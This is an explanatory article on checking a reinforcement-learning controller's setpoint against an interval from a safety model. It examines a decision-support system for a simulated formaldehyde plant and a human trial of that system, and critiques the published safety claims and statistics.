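# Checking a reinforcement-learning controller's setpoint against an interval from a safety model

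## What the gating rule does

A setpoint is the target value that an operator or a program gives to a piece of equipment, such as 21 °C for a heater or 5.6 cubic metres an hour for a flow of nitrogen. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, can produce controllers that choose setpoints from moment to moment. These controllers can perform well, but an engineer cannot easily tell by inspecting one whether its next setpoint will be safe. One approach is to add a second model that is easier to understand and outputs a range of acceptable values, and to use the controller's setpoint only if it lies in that range. This is a form of shielding, which means placing a safety check between a learned controller and the system it controls.

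An invented greenhouse shows the rule at work. At six in the morning the learned controller proposes a heater setpoint of 21.3 °C. The second model, a short table based on the outside temperature and on what seedlings tolerate, accepts 18 to 22 °C at that hour, so the heater receives 21.3. Had the controller proposed 26, the heater would have received 20, a value that the grower chose in advance. The table is the safety model, its range is the allowed interval, the comparison is the gate, and the 20 °C is the fallback. As a formula:

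$$
u(s)=\begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in I(s)\\ f(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

Here *s* is the current state (the hour and the indoor and outdoor temperatures), *a* is the proposed setpoint, *I(s)* is the allowed interval, *f(s)* is the fallback, and *u(s)* is the value the heater receives. Because *I* depends on *s*, a setpoint of 21.3 may be allowed at dawn but not at noon.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) gives the same two-branch rule for actions of any kind. *Dynamic Influence Diagram-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework and Application for Decision Support* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas et al., 2023) uses a version of it to advise operators of a simulated formaldehyde plant. Control engineers call such a rule a safety filter. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen et al., 2026) divides a safety filter into a monitor,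 a fallback policy and a scheme for intervening. The gate's monitor is the test of whether *a* lies in *I(s)*. Most existing filters make the same either-or decision as the gate, according to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026).

### The learned controller and the simpler model

In reinforcement learning, time runs in steps. At each step the controller, or agent, observes the state and picks an action, here a setpoint. The system around it, the environment, moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. In the greenhouse the reward might be plant growth minus fuel cost. Training aims at the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

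$$
R=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t
$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy maps states to actions, and training searches for a policy with a high return. Many algorithms do this using Q-values, which estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state.

An engineer can learn very little from reading a policy that is a neural network. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 532,995 adjustable parameters for a simulated cruise-control task with only two possible actions. No single parameter corresponds to a rule that somebody could check. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) call assertions about such internal values opaque and uninformative for system safety, and add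 that networks are often overconfident when they are wrong. They write about networks that find runways in camera images, but a control network consists of the same kind of numbers. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a policy may be unsafe even when its reward is correct, because learned policies struggle with states unlike those in their training.

A cruder model can do better because it has an easier job. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water leaves the tank at 0 to 1 litre a second and enters at 1 to 2 litres a second while the inlet valve is open. After every switch, the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds. Nobody knows exactly how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so the learner has to find the schedule that uses the least energy.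 The bounds on the flows are enough to show that the valve must not open above 93 litres, because from 94, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the tank to 100. Such a model can leave out most of the physics, as long as it is conservative and covers everything the real tank might do. Krasowski and colleagues write that hard guarantees are not available where no such model exists.

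### Three meanings of the allowed interval

Two gates with the same formula can offer very different protection, depending on what the modeller puts into *I(s)*.

In the ideal case, *I(s)* contains exactly the safe values, so the rule accepts every safe value and rejects every unsafe one. Wang and colleagues describe numerical methods that come close to this ideal, mainly for systems with few state variables and known equations.

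More often, *I(s)* contains only the safe values that the designers could verify, meaning prove safe relative to a stated formal model. Krasowski and colleagues describe the verified actions as a subset of the safe actions, which are themselves a subset of all actions. An accepted value is still safe, as far as the formal model fits the real system. A rejection means only that the value was not proved safe, so 22.4 °C might do the greenhouse seedlings no harm.

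An interval can also hold the values that score best in the model, in which case the guarantee largely disappears. Suppose the greenhouse model divides the scale into one-degree bands, scores each band for expected benefit, and returns the band with the highest score. The band from 20 to 21 scores 9.0 and the band from 21 to 22 scores 8.9. The gate then rejects 21.3, although the model rates that band almost as highly and both bands may be safe. The opposite error, accepting an unsafe value, is worse. In every state, some band scores highest, even if no setpoint is safe, so a value can pass the gate simply because the alternatives scored lower. Passing the gate therefore shows only that the two models agree. Mietkiewicz and colleagues use this kind of interval. Their model picks the option with the highest expected utility, and that option is a band rather than a point because the model works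 with data cut into discrete steps. The width of the band therefore reflects the modeller's choice of steps and includes no safety margin.

The safe setpoints may also not form a single interval. *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning* (Grams, 2023) describes a drone choosing a heading among obstacles, where the permitted headings form two intervals and the headings between them lead to a collision.

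### The four outcomes

Whatever the interval means, each proposed value ends up in one of four cells:

| | The value is safe | The value is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the allowed interval | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| Outside the allowed interval | false rejection | correct rejection |

A false acceptance can cause an accident, while a false rejection reduces performance, and if false rejections are frequent, the learned controller contributes almost nothing. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measures that correspond to three of the cells. Safety gain is the hazard that a monitor removes through correct rejections, residual hazard is what remains through false acceptances, and availability cost is the performance lost through false rejections. To compute these measures, an evaluator needs a source other than the safety model under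 test to determine which values were truly safe.

Whether the gating rule can reject safe setpoints or accept unsafe ones depends on what the interval contains. If it contains exactly the safe values, the rule makes neither error. If it contains only values verified as safe, the rule can reject safe setpoints but won't accept unsafe ones, as long as the formal model behind the verification holds. If it contains the values that the safety model scores highest, the rule can make both errors.

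### What happens after a rejection

The simplest fallback is a fixed number, like the grower's 20 °C. Krasowski and colleagues found two general kinds in the literature: a random draw from the verified actions, and the action of a failsafe controller, which human feedback can replace. The failsafe controller may be a well-tried baseline, as in the established Simplex architecture, which keeps a trusted controller ready to take over from an untrusted one. With methods that plan several steps ahead, the system can also carry on with the rest of its previous plan when the planner finds no new solution. It does so until the planner succeeds again or the system reaches a state where it can remain safely.

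The system can also shut down, but stopping is itself a manoeuvre that must be carried out safely. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires a fail-safe policy to reach a minimal-risk condition in finite time and to respect the safety limits on the way. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) warns that a naively executed fallback can create new hazards. *Physical AI* (2026) lists practical conditions: fresh state estimates, corrective actions that the equipment can carry out, a fallback for when the computation itself fails, and rules for returning control afterwards.

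In the formaldehyde system, the fallback is the interval itself, which appears on the operator's screen with the procedure to follow. The operator can pick a value from the interval, perhaps using knowledge of the plant that is not in either model, or decide to wait. In an automatic loop, a heater or valve needs a single setpoint, so *f(s)* has to be one number. The designer must add a rule for choosing it, such as taking the midpoint of the interval or the end nearest to the rejected proposal. A midpoint can be unsafe when there are two permitted intervals. For the drone, the heading halfway between them may lead straight into the obstacle.

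### Safe for one step, and safe for good

So far "safe" has meant only that nothing goes wrong immediately, which is too weak. Suppose the water tank holds 95 litres and the valve, closed for some time, now opens. After one second the level is at most 97 litres, within the limit. But the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, and in the worst case the level reaches 99 and then 101 litres. A gate that checked only one second ahead would accept the opening, and a second later no safe action would be left, because closing the valve would break the three-second rule and leaving it open would risk an overflow.

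Looking further ahead does not solve the problem in general. Miller and colleagues show this with a system of three states. In the first, the backup controller stays put and the untrusted controller moves to the second. From the second state, both controllers lead to the third, which is unsafe. A one-step check permits the move to the second state, after which neither controller can avoid the unsafe state. A ten-step check fails in the same way if there is a chain of eleven states between the first state and the unsafe one, and both controllers can only move along it towards the unsafe state.

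The remedy is to check whether the next state belongs to an invariant safe set. Call this set *S*. Every state in *S* respects the safety limits, and from every state in *S* at least one action leads to a state that is again in *S*. Written with *F(s, a)* for the state that follows when the system takes action *a* in state *s*, the allowed set becomes

$$
I(s)=\{a : F(s,a)\in S\}
$$

and the designer chooses a fallback *f(s)* from this set. The guarantee follows by induction. The system starts in *S*. If the gate accepts the proposal, the next state is in *S* by the definition of *I(s)*; if it rejects the proposal, the fallback also leads to a state in *S*. The same argument applies at every later step, so the system never leaves *S*. For the tank, *S* has to record how long the valve has been in its present position as well as the water level.

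This protection can also block safe actions. Designers often build *S* around one fallback controller and include only states from which that controller can keep the system safe. Miller and colleagues change their example so that the untrusted controller leads from the second state back to the first, while the backup controller still leads from the second state to the unsafe one. The untrusted controller could now run forever without harm, but the gate rejects it at every step because the backup controller could not keep the system safe from the second state. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) states more generally that any fallback is acceptable if the monitor can predict accurately whether it will succeed, but a weak one forces frequent interventions and confines the system to a smaller set of states.

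The definition also covers only the state at each step, and Wang and colleagues caution that in practice safety between steps needs attention too. A setpoint is only a target, and the lower-level controller that drives the equipment towards it may overshoot. A greenhouse heading for a harmless 22 °C, for example, might briefly reach 24 °C. Reference governors, an established family of methods that Wang and colleagues mention, adjust the setpoint so that the system stays within its limits on the way to the target.

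### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort methods for handling unsafe actions into three groups. Replacement substitutes a fallback for an unsafe action. Projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest allowed one. Masking lets the controller choose only among allowed actions.

The gate is a case of replacement. If the controller proposes 26 °C, replacement sets the greenhouse to 20 °C, and projection sets it to 22 °C, the upper end of the interval. Under masking, the controller could not have proposed 26 °C. Measuring how much the choice affects performance takes experiments, but one difference follows from the formula. When a learned controller keeps proposing values around the edge of the interval, a gate with a distant fallback makes the applied value jump back and forth between the edge and the fallback. Wang and colleagues call this chatter, and they describe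 correction to the nearest safe action as the smoother alternative.

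## A learned setpoint checked by an influence diagram in a chemical plant simulator

Chatter does less harm when a person applies the recommendations by hand. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, a decision-support system advises a control-room operator after a fault, and the operator sets the values. Mietkiewicz and colleagues presented a first version at a conference in 2023, and Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave a fuller account in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*. Their safety model is a dynamic influence diagram, a probabilistic model that forecasts the state of the plant and ranks the operator's options. Their learned controllers are neural networks that each propose one setpoint.

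### The plant and its faults

The simulated plant makes 10,000 kg an hour of a 30% formaldehyde solution by partially oxidising methanol with air. Nitrogen flows into the methanol storage tank to maintain the pressure while a pump draws methanol out. The tank could explode if the pressure is too high or implode if it is too low. Low pressure could also let in air and create a flammable atmosphere. A companion paper on the same plant, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), lists this among the hazards.

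The researchers programmed three faults:

- The automatic pressure control of the tank fails, and the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator switches to a backup, which takes two minutes to start, and meanwhile lowers the pump power so that the pressure falls more slowly.
- A temperature controller in the heat-recovery section fails. Adjusting the cooling water in the absorber does not help, so a field operator goes to repair the fault while the control-room operator keeps the reactor from overheating.

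The first two faults share one model of the tank. For the third, the researchers considered it infeasible to model the whole process, so they built a partial model for that scenario alone.

### What an influence diagram contains

An influence diagram extends a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a graph in which each node stands for an uncertain quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first. The nodes with arrows into a given node are its parents. Each node has a table with the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete state of the system:

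$$
P(X)=\prod_{v} P\left(X_v \mid X_{\mathrm{pa}(v)}\right)
$$

Here *X_v* is the quantity at node *v* and *X_pa(v)* are its parents.

These ordinary nodes are called chance nodes. An influence diagram adds decision nodes, which represent the operator's options, and utility nodes, which assign a cost or benefit to outcomes. In the tank model, the decision nodes cover automatic control (on or off), the nitrogen supply (primary or backup), and the setpoints for nitrogen flow and pump power. The chance nodes include the mass of nitrogen in the tank, the gas volume, the pressure, possible faults, and two consequences, "tank explosion" and "tank implosion". The utility nodes express the consequences in money. For example, an explosion costs about 1 million US dollars.

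The modeller makes the diagram dynamic by copying it once for each time step and linking the copies. The tank model has ten one-minute steps. The first copy takes the measured pressure at time zero, updates the nitrogen mass, and predicts the next pressure from that mass and the gas volume. Each prediction feeds the next copy, so the system can warn of events up to ten minutes ahead.

The decision nodes in later copies depend on the predicted pressure, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues set them up on the assumption that the operator decides correctly every minute. A recommendation may therefore rank highest only for an operator who acts promptly, although the system recalculates it from new readings as the situation changes. The forecast also stops after ten minutes, so a setpoint that leads to trouble in the twelfth minute is not penalized. The fixed-horizon checks in the previous section have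 the same weakness.

### Detecting a fault

Under automatic control and without a fault, the nitrogen flow is about 3.9 to 4 cubic metres an hour. A much lower reading while the control is on automatic does not fit the model. The system detects such mismatches with a conflict measure:

$$
\mathrm{conf}(e)=\log\frac{\prod_i P(e_i)}{P(e)}
$$

The *e_i* are the individual observations and *e* is all of them together. The numerator is the probability the observations would have together if they were unrelated. The denominator is the probability the model assigns to the whole set. Readings from a healthy plant are usually consistent with one another, so the denominator is larger and the logarithm is negative. A positive value means the readings are less probable together than they would be if they were unrelated, and the system flags a conflict. With only one observation, the two probabilities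 are equal and the measure is zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a probability of 0.9 to "automatic control is on", 0.07 to "the flow is low", and 0.018 to both at once. The product of the two separate probabilities is 0.063, which is 3.5 times the joint probability. The conflict measure is the natural logarithm of this ratio, 1.25. The system then checks whether a fault would explain the readings. Say the fault has a prior probability of 0.02, and the probability of the fault, automatic control and low flow together is 0.017. The product of the three separate probabilities is 0.00126, and the measure drops to −2.6, so the fault resolves the conflict. Given the readings, the probability of the fault rises from 0.02 to about 0.94 (0.017 divided by 0.018), and the system reports the fault to the operator as the likely cause.

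Such a diagnosis depends on which faults the modellers included, and sometimes two of them explain the same readings. When the main nitrogen supply fails, the first readings fit a fault in either the supply or the automatic control, and the model's initial diagnosis is a control valve failure. Ten seconds later the flow still does not match the setpoint, the conflict returns, and the diagnosis changes to a fault in the primary system.

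### From the pressure equation to a probability table

Once the system has a diagnosis, the diagram has to predict what each option would do to the tank. The prediction comes from the ideal gas law, in this form:

$$
P=\frac{M_g \times 8.314 \times 1000 \times 298}{28 \times V_G}
$$

*P* is the pressure in pascals, *M_g* the mass of nitrogen in kilograms and *V_G* the gas volume in cubic metres. The number 8.314 is the gas constant, 298 is the temperature in kelvin (25 °C), and 28 is the mass of a kilomole of nitrogen in kilograms. The factor of 1000 converts kilomoles to moles. For an invented tank with 100 cubic metres of gas and 114.5 kg of nitrogen, the calculation is

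$$
P=\frac{114.5 \times 8.314 \times 1000 \times 298}{28 \times 100}\approx 101{,}300\ \text{Pa}
$$

This is close to normal atmospheric pressure and lies between 101,200 and 102,600 Pa, the range in which the model's probability of an explosion is zero.

The paper's description of the equation mistakenly gives the temperature as 298 degrees Celsius, which would nearly double the pressure, and the molecular mass of methanol as 28, when it is 32. With 32 in the formula, the invented tank would be at about 88,700 Pa, well below the paper's critical lower limit of 96,800 Pa. The equation is correct for nitrogen at room temperature, so the mistakes seem to be only in the text. The equation does simplify the tank by fixing the temperature and leaving out methanol vapour.

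The nodes of the diagram hold intervals, so the equation cannot go in directly. The modellers divided each quantity into intervals and drew 25 values from each interval of the parent nodes, mass and volume. They put these values through the equation and used the share of results in each pressure interval as the probability. To keep the arithmetic short, take a mass between 114 and 116 kg and hold the volume at exactly 100 cubic metres. Spreading 25 masses evenly over the interval gives this column of the table:

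| Pressure | Results out of 25 | Probability in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Below 101,200 Pa | 5 | 0.20 |
| 101,200 to 102,600 Pa | 19 | 0.76 |
| Above 102,600 Pa | 1 | 0.04 |

In this shortened example, no probability between 0 and 4% can appear. If the software combines every mass with every volume, there are 625 results and the smallest probability above zero is 0.16%, but the paper doesn't say whether it does this. Either way, an outcome rarer than one sample may get a probability of zero, and a 1 million dollar accident with a probability of zero adds nothing to the ranking. The diagram also loses some precision at every step. Once it has placed the mass between 114 and 116 kg, it no longer distinguishes 114.1 from 115.9, and the loss can build up over ten minutes.

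Narrower intervals would help, but they make the tables grow quickly. If the pressure had four parents with ten intervals each, its table would need 10,000 columns, compared with 100 for two such parents. To keep the table small, Mietkiewicz and colleagues routed the other influences on pressure through mass and volume. They also report that dividing every variable finely makes the computation impractically slow. Some tables, such as those for nitrogen flow and pump power, come from the control logic, not a physical equation, and the researchers list revising these tables as future work.

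### Choosing the range

The diagram ranks the options by expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In the 2023 paper, Mietkiewicz and colleagues divide the nitrogen flow into ranges from 0–1 to 6–7 normal cubic metres an hour. (A normal cubic metre is the amount of gas that fills a cubic metre at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure, about 1.25 kg for nitrogen.) The outcome is whether a low-pressure alarm occurs. The printed formula for an option *a_i* with outcomes *h_j* and observations *e* is

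$$
EU(a_i)=\sum_j U(a_i,h_j)\,P(h_j\mid e)
$$

The system recommends the option with the highest expected utility. As printed, the formula gives the alarm the same probability for every flow, because *P(h_j | e)* depends on the observations and not on the option. If an alarm costs 10,000 dollars whatever the flow and has a probability of 0.3 given the readings, every range has an expected utility of −3,000 dollars, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one. The printed form suits choices that don't affect the outcome, such as whether to carry an umbrella, which doesn't change the chance of rain. Nitrogen flow does affect the alarm, so the probability has to be *P(h_j | a_i, e)*. If the alarm has a probability of 0.6 at a flow of 1–2 and 0.1 at 4–5, the expected utilities are −6,000 and −1,000 dollars, so 4–5 is the better range.

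The diagram probably calculates this correctly. Its setpoint node influences the physical quantities, which influence the consequences, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues write that each decision changes the probabilities of the outcomes. Still, the 2024 paper and the companion paper by Abbas and colleagues both repeat the formula without the action.

Another slip in the 2024 paper is the statement that an explosion becomes inevitable if the pressure falls below 96,800 Pa. This must mean an implosion, since the next sentence links implosion to falling pressure. If the same error is in the model's tables, they attach the wrong cost to low pressure. The researchers have published the models and code, so readers can check.

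### The learned setpoint

A range of flows leaves the operator with a choice that can matter. In the invented tank with 100 cubic metres of gas, a flow of 7 adds about 0.6 kg more nitrogen in ten minutes than a flow of 4. This raises the pressure by about 550 Pa more, which is over a third of the width of the pressure range from 101,200 to 102,600 Pa. The learning agents are meant to replace the range of flows with one value.

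The agents use an established algorithm called twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient, or TD3. One neural network, the actor, turns recent readings and the previous expert action into a setpoint. Two other networks, the critics, estimate the Q-value of that setpoint. Learned Q-values tend to be too high, so TD3 trains the critics towards a target that uses the lower of two estimates:

$$
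y=r+\gamma(1-d)\min(Q_1,Q_2)
$$

The reward *r* and the discount factor γ are as before, and *d* is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise. The algorithm is called "delayed" because it updates the actor less often than the critics to keep training stable. The agents train online in the simulator.

The reward at each step is minus the total distance of the process variables from their own setpoints:

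$$
r=-\sum_{i}\left|y_{i}-y_{i,\mathrm{sp}}\right|
$$

If the tank pressure is the only variable and its target is 101,900 Pa, a pressure of 100,900 Pa gives a reward of −1,000 and a pressure of 101,200 Pa gives −700. The agent therefore learns to choose nitrogen flows that bring the pressure back to its target. The formula has no weights, so if the readings are unscaled, a pressure error of 500 Pa lowers the reward much more than a temperature error of 20 degrees.

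The agent's penalty also has no term for accidents. It grows by the same amount for each additional pascal, whether the tank is near its target or near implosion, while the influence diagram assigns a large cost to the accident itself. The two models therefore have different objectives. When they disagree, the agent's setpoint might be dangerous, or it might just restore the pressure faster than a setpoint in the diagram's preferred range would.

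Separate agents adjust the nitrogen flow, the pump power and the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, an approach the researchers call a specialised reinforcement-learning agent. The diagram identifies the fault and activates the matching agent, which trains and runs only in the relevant states. A single agent for the whole plant would have to learn from all the data, much of it irrelevant to any particular fault, and might never settle on a good policy. In the version of the training rule that Abbas and colleagues print, a specialised agent's output is added to an expert's action, so the network has to learn only a correction.

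Dividing the work this way makes learning easier, but the agent then depends on the diagram's diagnosis. If the diagnosis is wrong, the wrong agent may run. The interval that checks its output is based on the same diagnosis, so the gate cannot detect the error.

### The algorithm and the 5.6 example

The 2024 version of the algorithm works as follows:

1. Enter the current readings into the diagram and look for an anomaly. If there is none, advise the operator to keep monitoring the plant.
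2. If there is an anomaly, enter it into the diagram and find the state with the highest utility for each decision node.
3. Ignore the states that are already the default, and add the others to the list of recommended actions.
4. If the list contains an interval *I*, call the relevant agent and obtain its value *a*.
5. If *a* lies in *I*, show *a*. Otherwise, show *I*.

The 2023 version starts from a library of written procedures. It picks the procedure for the detected anomaly, or the one with the highest expected utility if there are several anomalies, and fills in the specific values. The comparison of *a* with *I* is the same.

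In the published example, the automatic pressure control has failed, the nitrogen flow is too low and the tank pressure has dropped below normal. According to the diagram, a control valve failure explains the readings, and the action with the highest utility is to switch off automatic control and set the flow by hand to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. The agent for nitrogen flow outputs 5.6, which is inside this range, so the operator sees 5.6 along with the steps to follow and the suspected fault. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a purple button next to an active suggestion that turns white when the operator accepts the suggestion.

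Now suppose the agent had output 7.4. The gate would reject the value, and the operator would see the same steps with "4 to 7" in place of a number. The screen would look the same if the agent had output 0.2, so the operator would not learn whether the agent's value was above or below the range, or by how much, even though a large disagreement might be a reason to question the diagnosis.

In this invented case, the rejection is also weak evidence of danger. The difference between 7.0 and 7.4 is about 0.08 kg of nitrogen in ten minutes, which changes the pressure in the 100-cubic-metre example by 74 Pa. In a smaller tank, with only 10 cubic metres of gas, the change would be about 740 Pa, half the width of the range in which the model rules out an explosion. If the later model kept the flow scale of the 2023 paper, which ends at 7, the diagram never scored 7.4.

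The gate checks only numerical setpoints. Recommendations to switch off automatic control, change to the backup nitrogen supply or call the supervisor come from the influence diagram with no independent check.

### Whether the interval makes the setpoint safe

Mietkiewicz and colleagues claim that their method keeps the recommendations "within safe operational limits". This claim is too strong, because the algorithm chooses the best-scoring range without any limit on the probability of an accident.

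A value inside the recommended range can be riskier than one outside it, because the diagram gives each range a single score that averages over its values. Suppose an explosion costs 1 million dollars, and its risk is 1% at flows from 1 to 4, zero from 4 to 6.5, and 3% from 6.5 to 7. The average risk from 4 to 7 is 0.5%, an expected cost of 5,000 dollars, compared with 10,000 dollars from 1 to 4, so the diagram recommends 4 to 7. The gate then accepts a proposal of 6.8, with an expected cost of 30,000 dollars, and rejects a proposal of 3, with an expected cost of 10,000. These risks are invented, and a real tank may not have this pattern, but the algorithm does not rule it out.

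A value outside the range can still be safe. In the published example, a proposal of 3.9 would fail the test, although 3.9 is within the plant's ordinary flow range under automatic control. With the pump at its usual power, it would presumably hold the pressure roughly level instead of raising it, which is a poor way to recover from low pressure but not necessarily dangerous.

The gate's strictness depends on how the modellers divided the flow, because the interval is one of the diagram's discrete steps. With the one-unit ranges of the 2023 paper, the best option might be 5–6, and 5.6 would pass. With ranges a tenth of a unit wide, the best option might be 5.3–5.4, and the gate would reject 5.6 even though the plant had not changed. Finer ranges would make the diagram's pressure predictions more accurate, but the gate would also reject more of the agent's values. With a single range covering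 the whole scale, the gate would accept every value on the scale. Neither paper explains how the one-unit options of 2023 became the range from 4 to 7 in the 2024 example, or why this width suits a safety check.

Abbas and colleagues call the range from 4 to 7 the diagram's "confidence interval", and they write of a "confidence threshold" that adds a layer of safety. The term "confidence interval" makes the range sound better founded than it is. In statistics, a 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The range from 4 to 7 has no such success rate, and its width does not measure how sure anyone is about the best flow or the safe one.

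The two models are also less independent than they seem, because the agents learn in the simulator and the diagram uses the physical equations of the same simulated process. If these equations misrepresent a real plant, the agent and the diagram can share the error and agree on a wrong setpoint. The rule would have to be tested on a real plant, or at least in a different simulator, before agreement between the models could count as evidence about real equipment.

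The gate does stop a network's absurd values, such as a nitrogen flow of 60 cubic metres an hour, from reaching the operator. Any number the operator sees lies within a recommendation that an engineer can trace through the diagram, from the readings to the costs. This protection is only as good as the equations, probabilities and costs that experts put into the diagram. It comes with no proof of safety, unlike the intervals in the cruise-control system described in a later section.

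### How often the gate rejected a value

Neither paper that sets out the rule reports how often the agent's value fell outside the interval, which makes the gate hard to evaluate. If the gate never rejected a value, the operators in the experiment received the same advice they would have received without it. If it rejected most values, the agents contributed little and the operators worked mainly with ranges. The trial compared people who had the whole support system with people who had none of it, so its results cannot separate the effect of the gate from that of the diagram.

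In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, a preprint of the companion paper on the same experiment, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) calculated how far participants' settings deviated from the agent's suggestions. For this comparison, they treated the suggestions as "ideally optimal", citing the experiment's controlled design and a correlation between larger deviations and worse consequences. The correlation is weak evidence, because participants who had lost control of the plant might deviate more for that reason alone. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the case for the gate, which is that nobody should trust the agent's output without a check.

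According to the published review record of the 2024 paper by Mietkiewicz and colleagues, the journal's reviewers asked for a fuller literature review, more detail on the equations and statistics, and a longer discussion. None of them questioned the choice of interval or asked for evidence that checking the setpoint against it made the recommendations safer.

Anyone with access to the simulator, which is not public, could easily count rejections by recording the agent's value and the diagram's interval at each recommendation. To find the false rejections, a researcher could restart the simulation from the state in which each rejection occurred, apply the rejected value and check whether the tank stayed within its pressure limits. Doing the same with the accepted values would reveal the false acceptances.

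## The trial of the plant system with human participants

The researchers tested the whole support system on people but did not report how often the gate rejected a value. Mietkiewicz and colleagues recruited 48 volunteers, most of them master's students in chemical engineering; 23 worked without the system and 25 with it. Abbas and colleagues, who analysed the same experiment, give a total of 47 but the same group sizes, which add up to 48. On a scale of 1 to 5, both groups rated their familiarity with the process industry at 3 on average and with control rooms at 2.

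### What the participants saw and did

Every participant faced all three faults described in the previous section. Each scenario lasted 15 to 18 minutes and was followed by a questionnaire and a break. The simulator has 80 alarms, including some nuisance alarms unrelated to the problem. The third fault, in the temperature control, was the most demanding because it came with a flood of alarms.

Both groups had a support panel with an alarm list, a production graph and written procedures. Participants handled an alarm by clicking on it and working through its procedure. The supported group also had a suggestion box, which could show the likely cause of a fault before any alarm sounded. It listed only the necessary steps, with the setpoint or range to use. A button blinked whenever the suggestion changed.

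### Faster reactions, similar outcomes

The clearest benefit was speed. Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured a reaction time, which ended when the participant took the first step of the procedure (such as switching the nitrogen valve to manual), and a response time, which ended when the participant had set the right value. The averages below are presumably in seconds.

| Fault | Measure | Without support | With support | p-value |
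|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | Reaction | 276 | 107 | below 0.01 |
| Pressure control | Response | 339 | 259 | 0.07 |
| Nitrogen supply | Reaction | 267 | 63 | below 0.01 |
| Nitrogen supply | Response | 361 | 155 | below 0.01 |
| Temperature control | Reaction | 190 | 117 | 0.14 |
| Temperature control | Response | 788 | 680 | 0.08 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the support had no effect. The researchers used the common threshold of 0.05, which three of the six differences meet.

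The supported participants had an advantage at the start because the suggestion box told them what was wrong and what to do first, while the others had to notice an alarm and find the procedure. Once they had started, the supported participants were not clearly faster. If both times are measured from the same moment, they took an average of 152 seconds to get from the first step to the right value in the first scenario, compared with 63 seconds for the other group. In the second scenario, the averages were 91 and 95 seconds. An exact setpoint should help most when the participant is choosing a number, but these averages show no benefit. They don't show that it slowed anyone down either, because Abbas and colleagues define response time by the last relevant control action, so a participant who kept following updated recommendations would get a longer time.

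Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the first scenario, the supported group's reaction times had a mean of 107 seconds and a standard deviation of 131, so some participants must have been much slower than the rest. It is also unclear how many people the table covers. Mietkiewicz and colleagues write that they analysed 21 participants per group. But if the times are whole seconds, eight of the twelve averages, as printed to two decimals, cannot come from 21 people, though all eight could come from 23.

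The researchers also graded overall performance by how quickly participants cleared the low-pressure alarm. The fastest quarter counted as "optimal", the next quarter as "good" and everyone else as "poor". This grade ranks participants against one another, so about half are graded "poor" however safe the plant was. The supported group did better in the first scenario, the difference was borderline in the second (p = 0.05), and there was no detectable difference in the third (p = 1.00).

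Abbas and colleagues measured safety more directly by recording whether each run ended safely or with air in the tank, a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor. The outcomes were nearly the same for both groups. On this evidence, the support system made participants faster but did not make the plant noticeably safer.

The two versions of that paper also differ on overall performance. In the preprint by Abbas and colleagues, the results section reports that the group without support performed better, but the discussion reports that the supported group did. Both sections of the published version report that the supported group performed better. The researchers do not explain the change. A scale on which high numbers meant slow recovery would explain it, but that is a guess.

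In the third scenario, the agent for the reactor's cooling water raised and lowered its recommended setpoint in a wave-like pattern, which called for constant and abrupt changes. A program can easily make these changes, but they are difficult for someone who is also handling alarms. Abbas and colleagues found that the supported participants followed the procedures less accurately in this scenario and reported a higher workload. They suggest that future agents should account for human delay. The gate does not prevent this pattern, because it checks each value separately and every value in the wave can lie inside the allowed interval.

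### Workload and stress

After each scenario, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard workload questionnaire. The index is the average of six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues found lower frustration in the supported group, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.04 in two tests. The other five ratings and the overall index did not differ significantly. With six independent ratings and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26%. A simple correction divides the threshold by six, giving 0.008, and neither p-value for frustration is below that. The abstract's claim that the system can reduce cognitive workload therefore rests on one fairly weak result.

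Smartwatches recorded the participants' heart rate, skin temperature and electrodermal activity (the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating). Data were available for 14 people without support and 17 with it. Heart rate was somewhat lower with support (p = 0.05 in one test and 0.09 in another), and the other two measures did not differ significantly. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the system may reduce stress, but they used raw readings, so a few people with naturally slow pulses could have produced the difference. Abbas and colleagues, who scaled the data differently, also report a lower pulse in the supported group, but their finding of higher electrodermal activity and skin temperature does not support the same conclusion.

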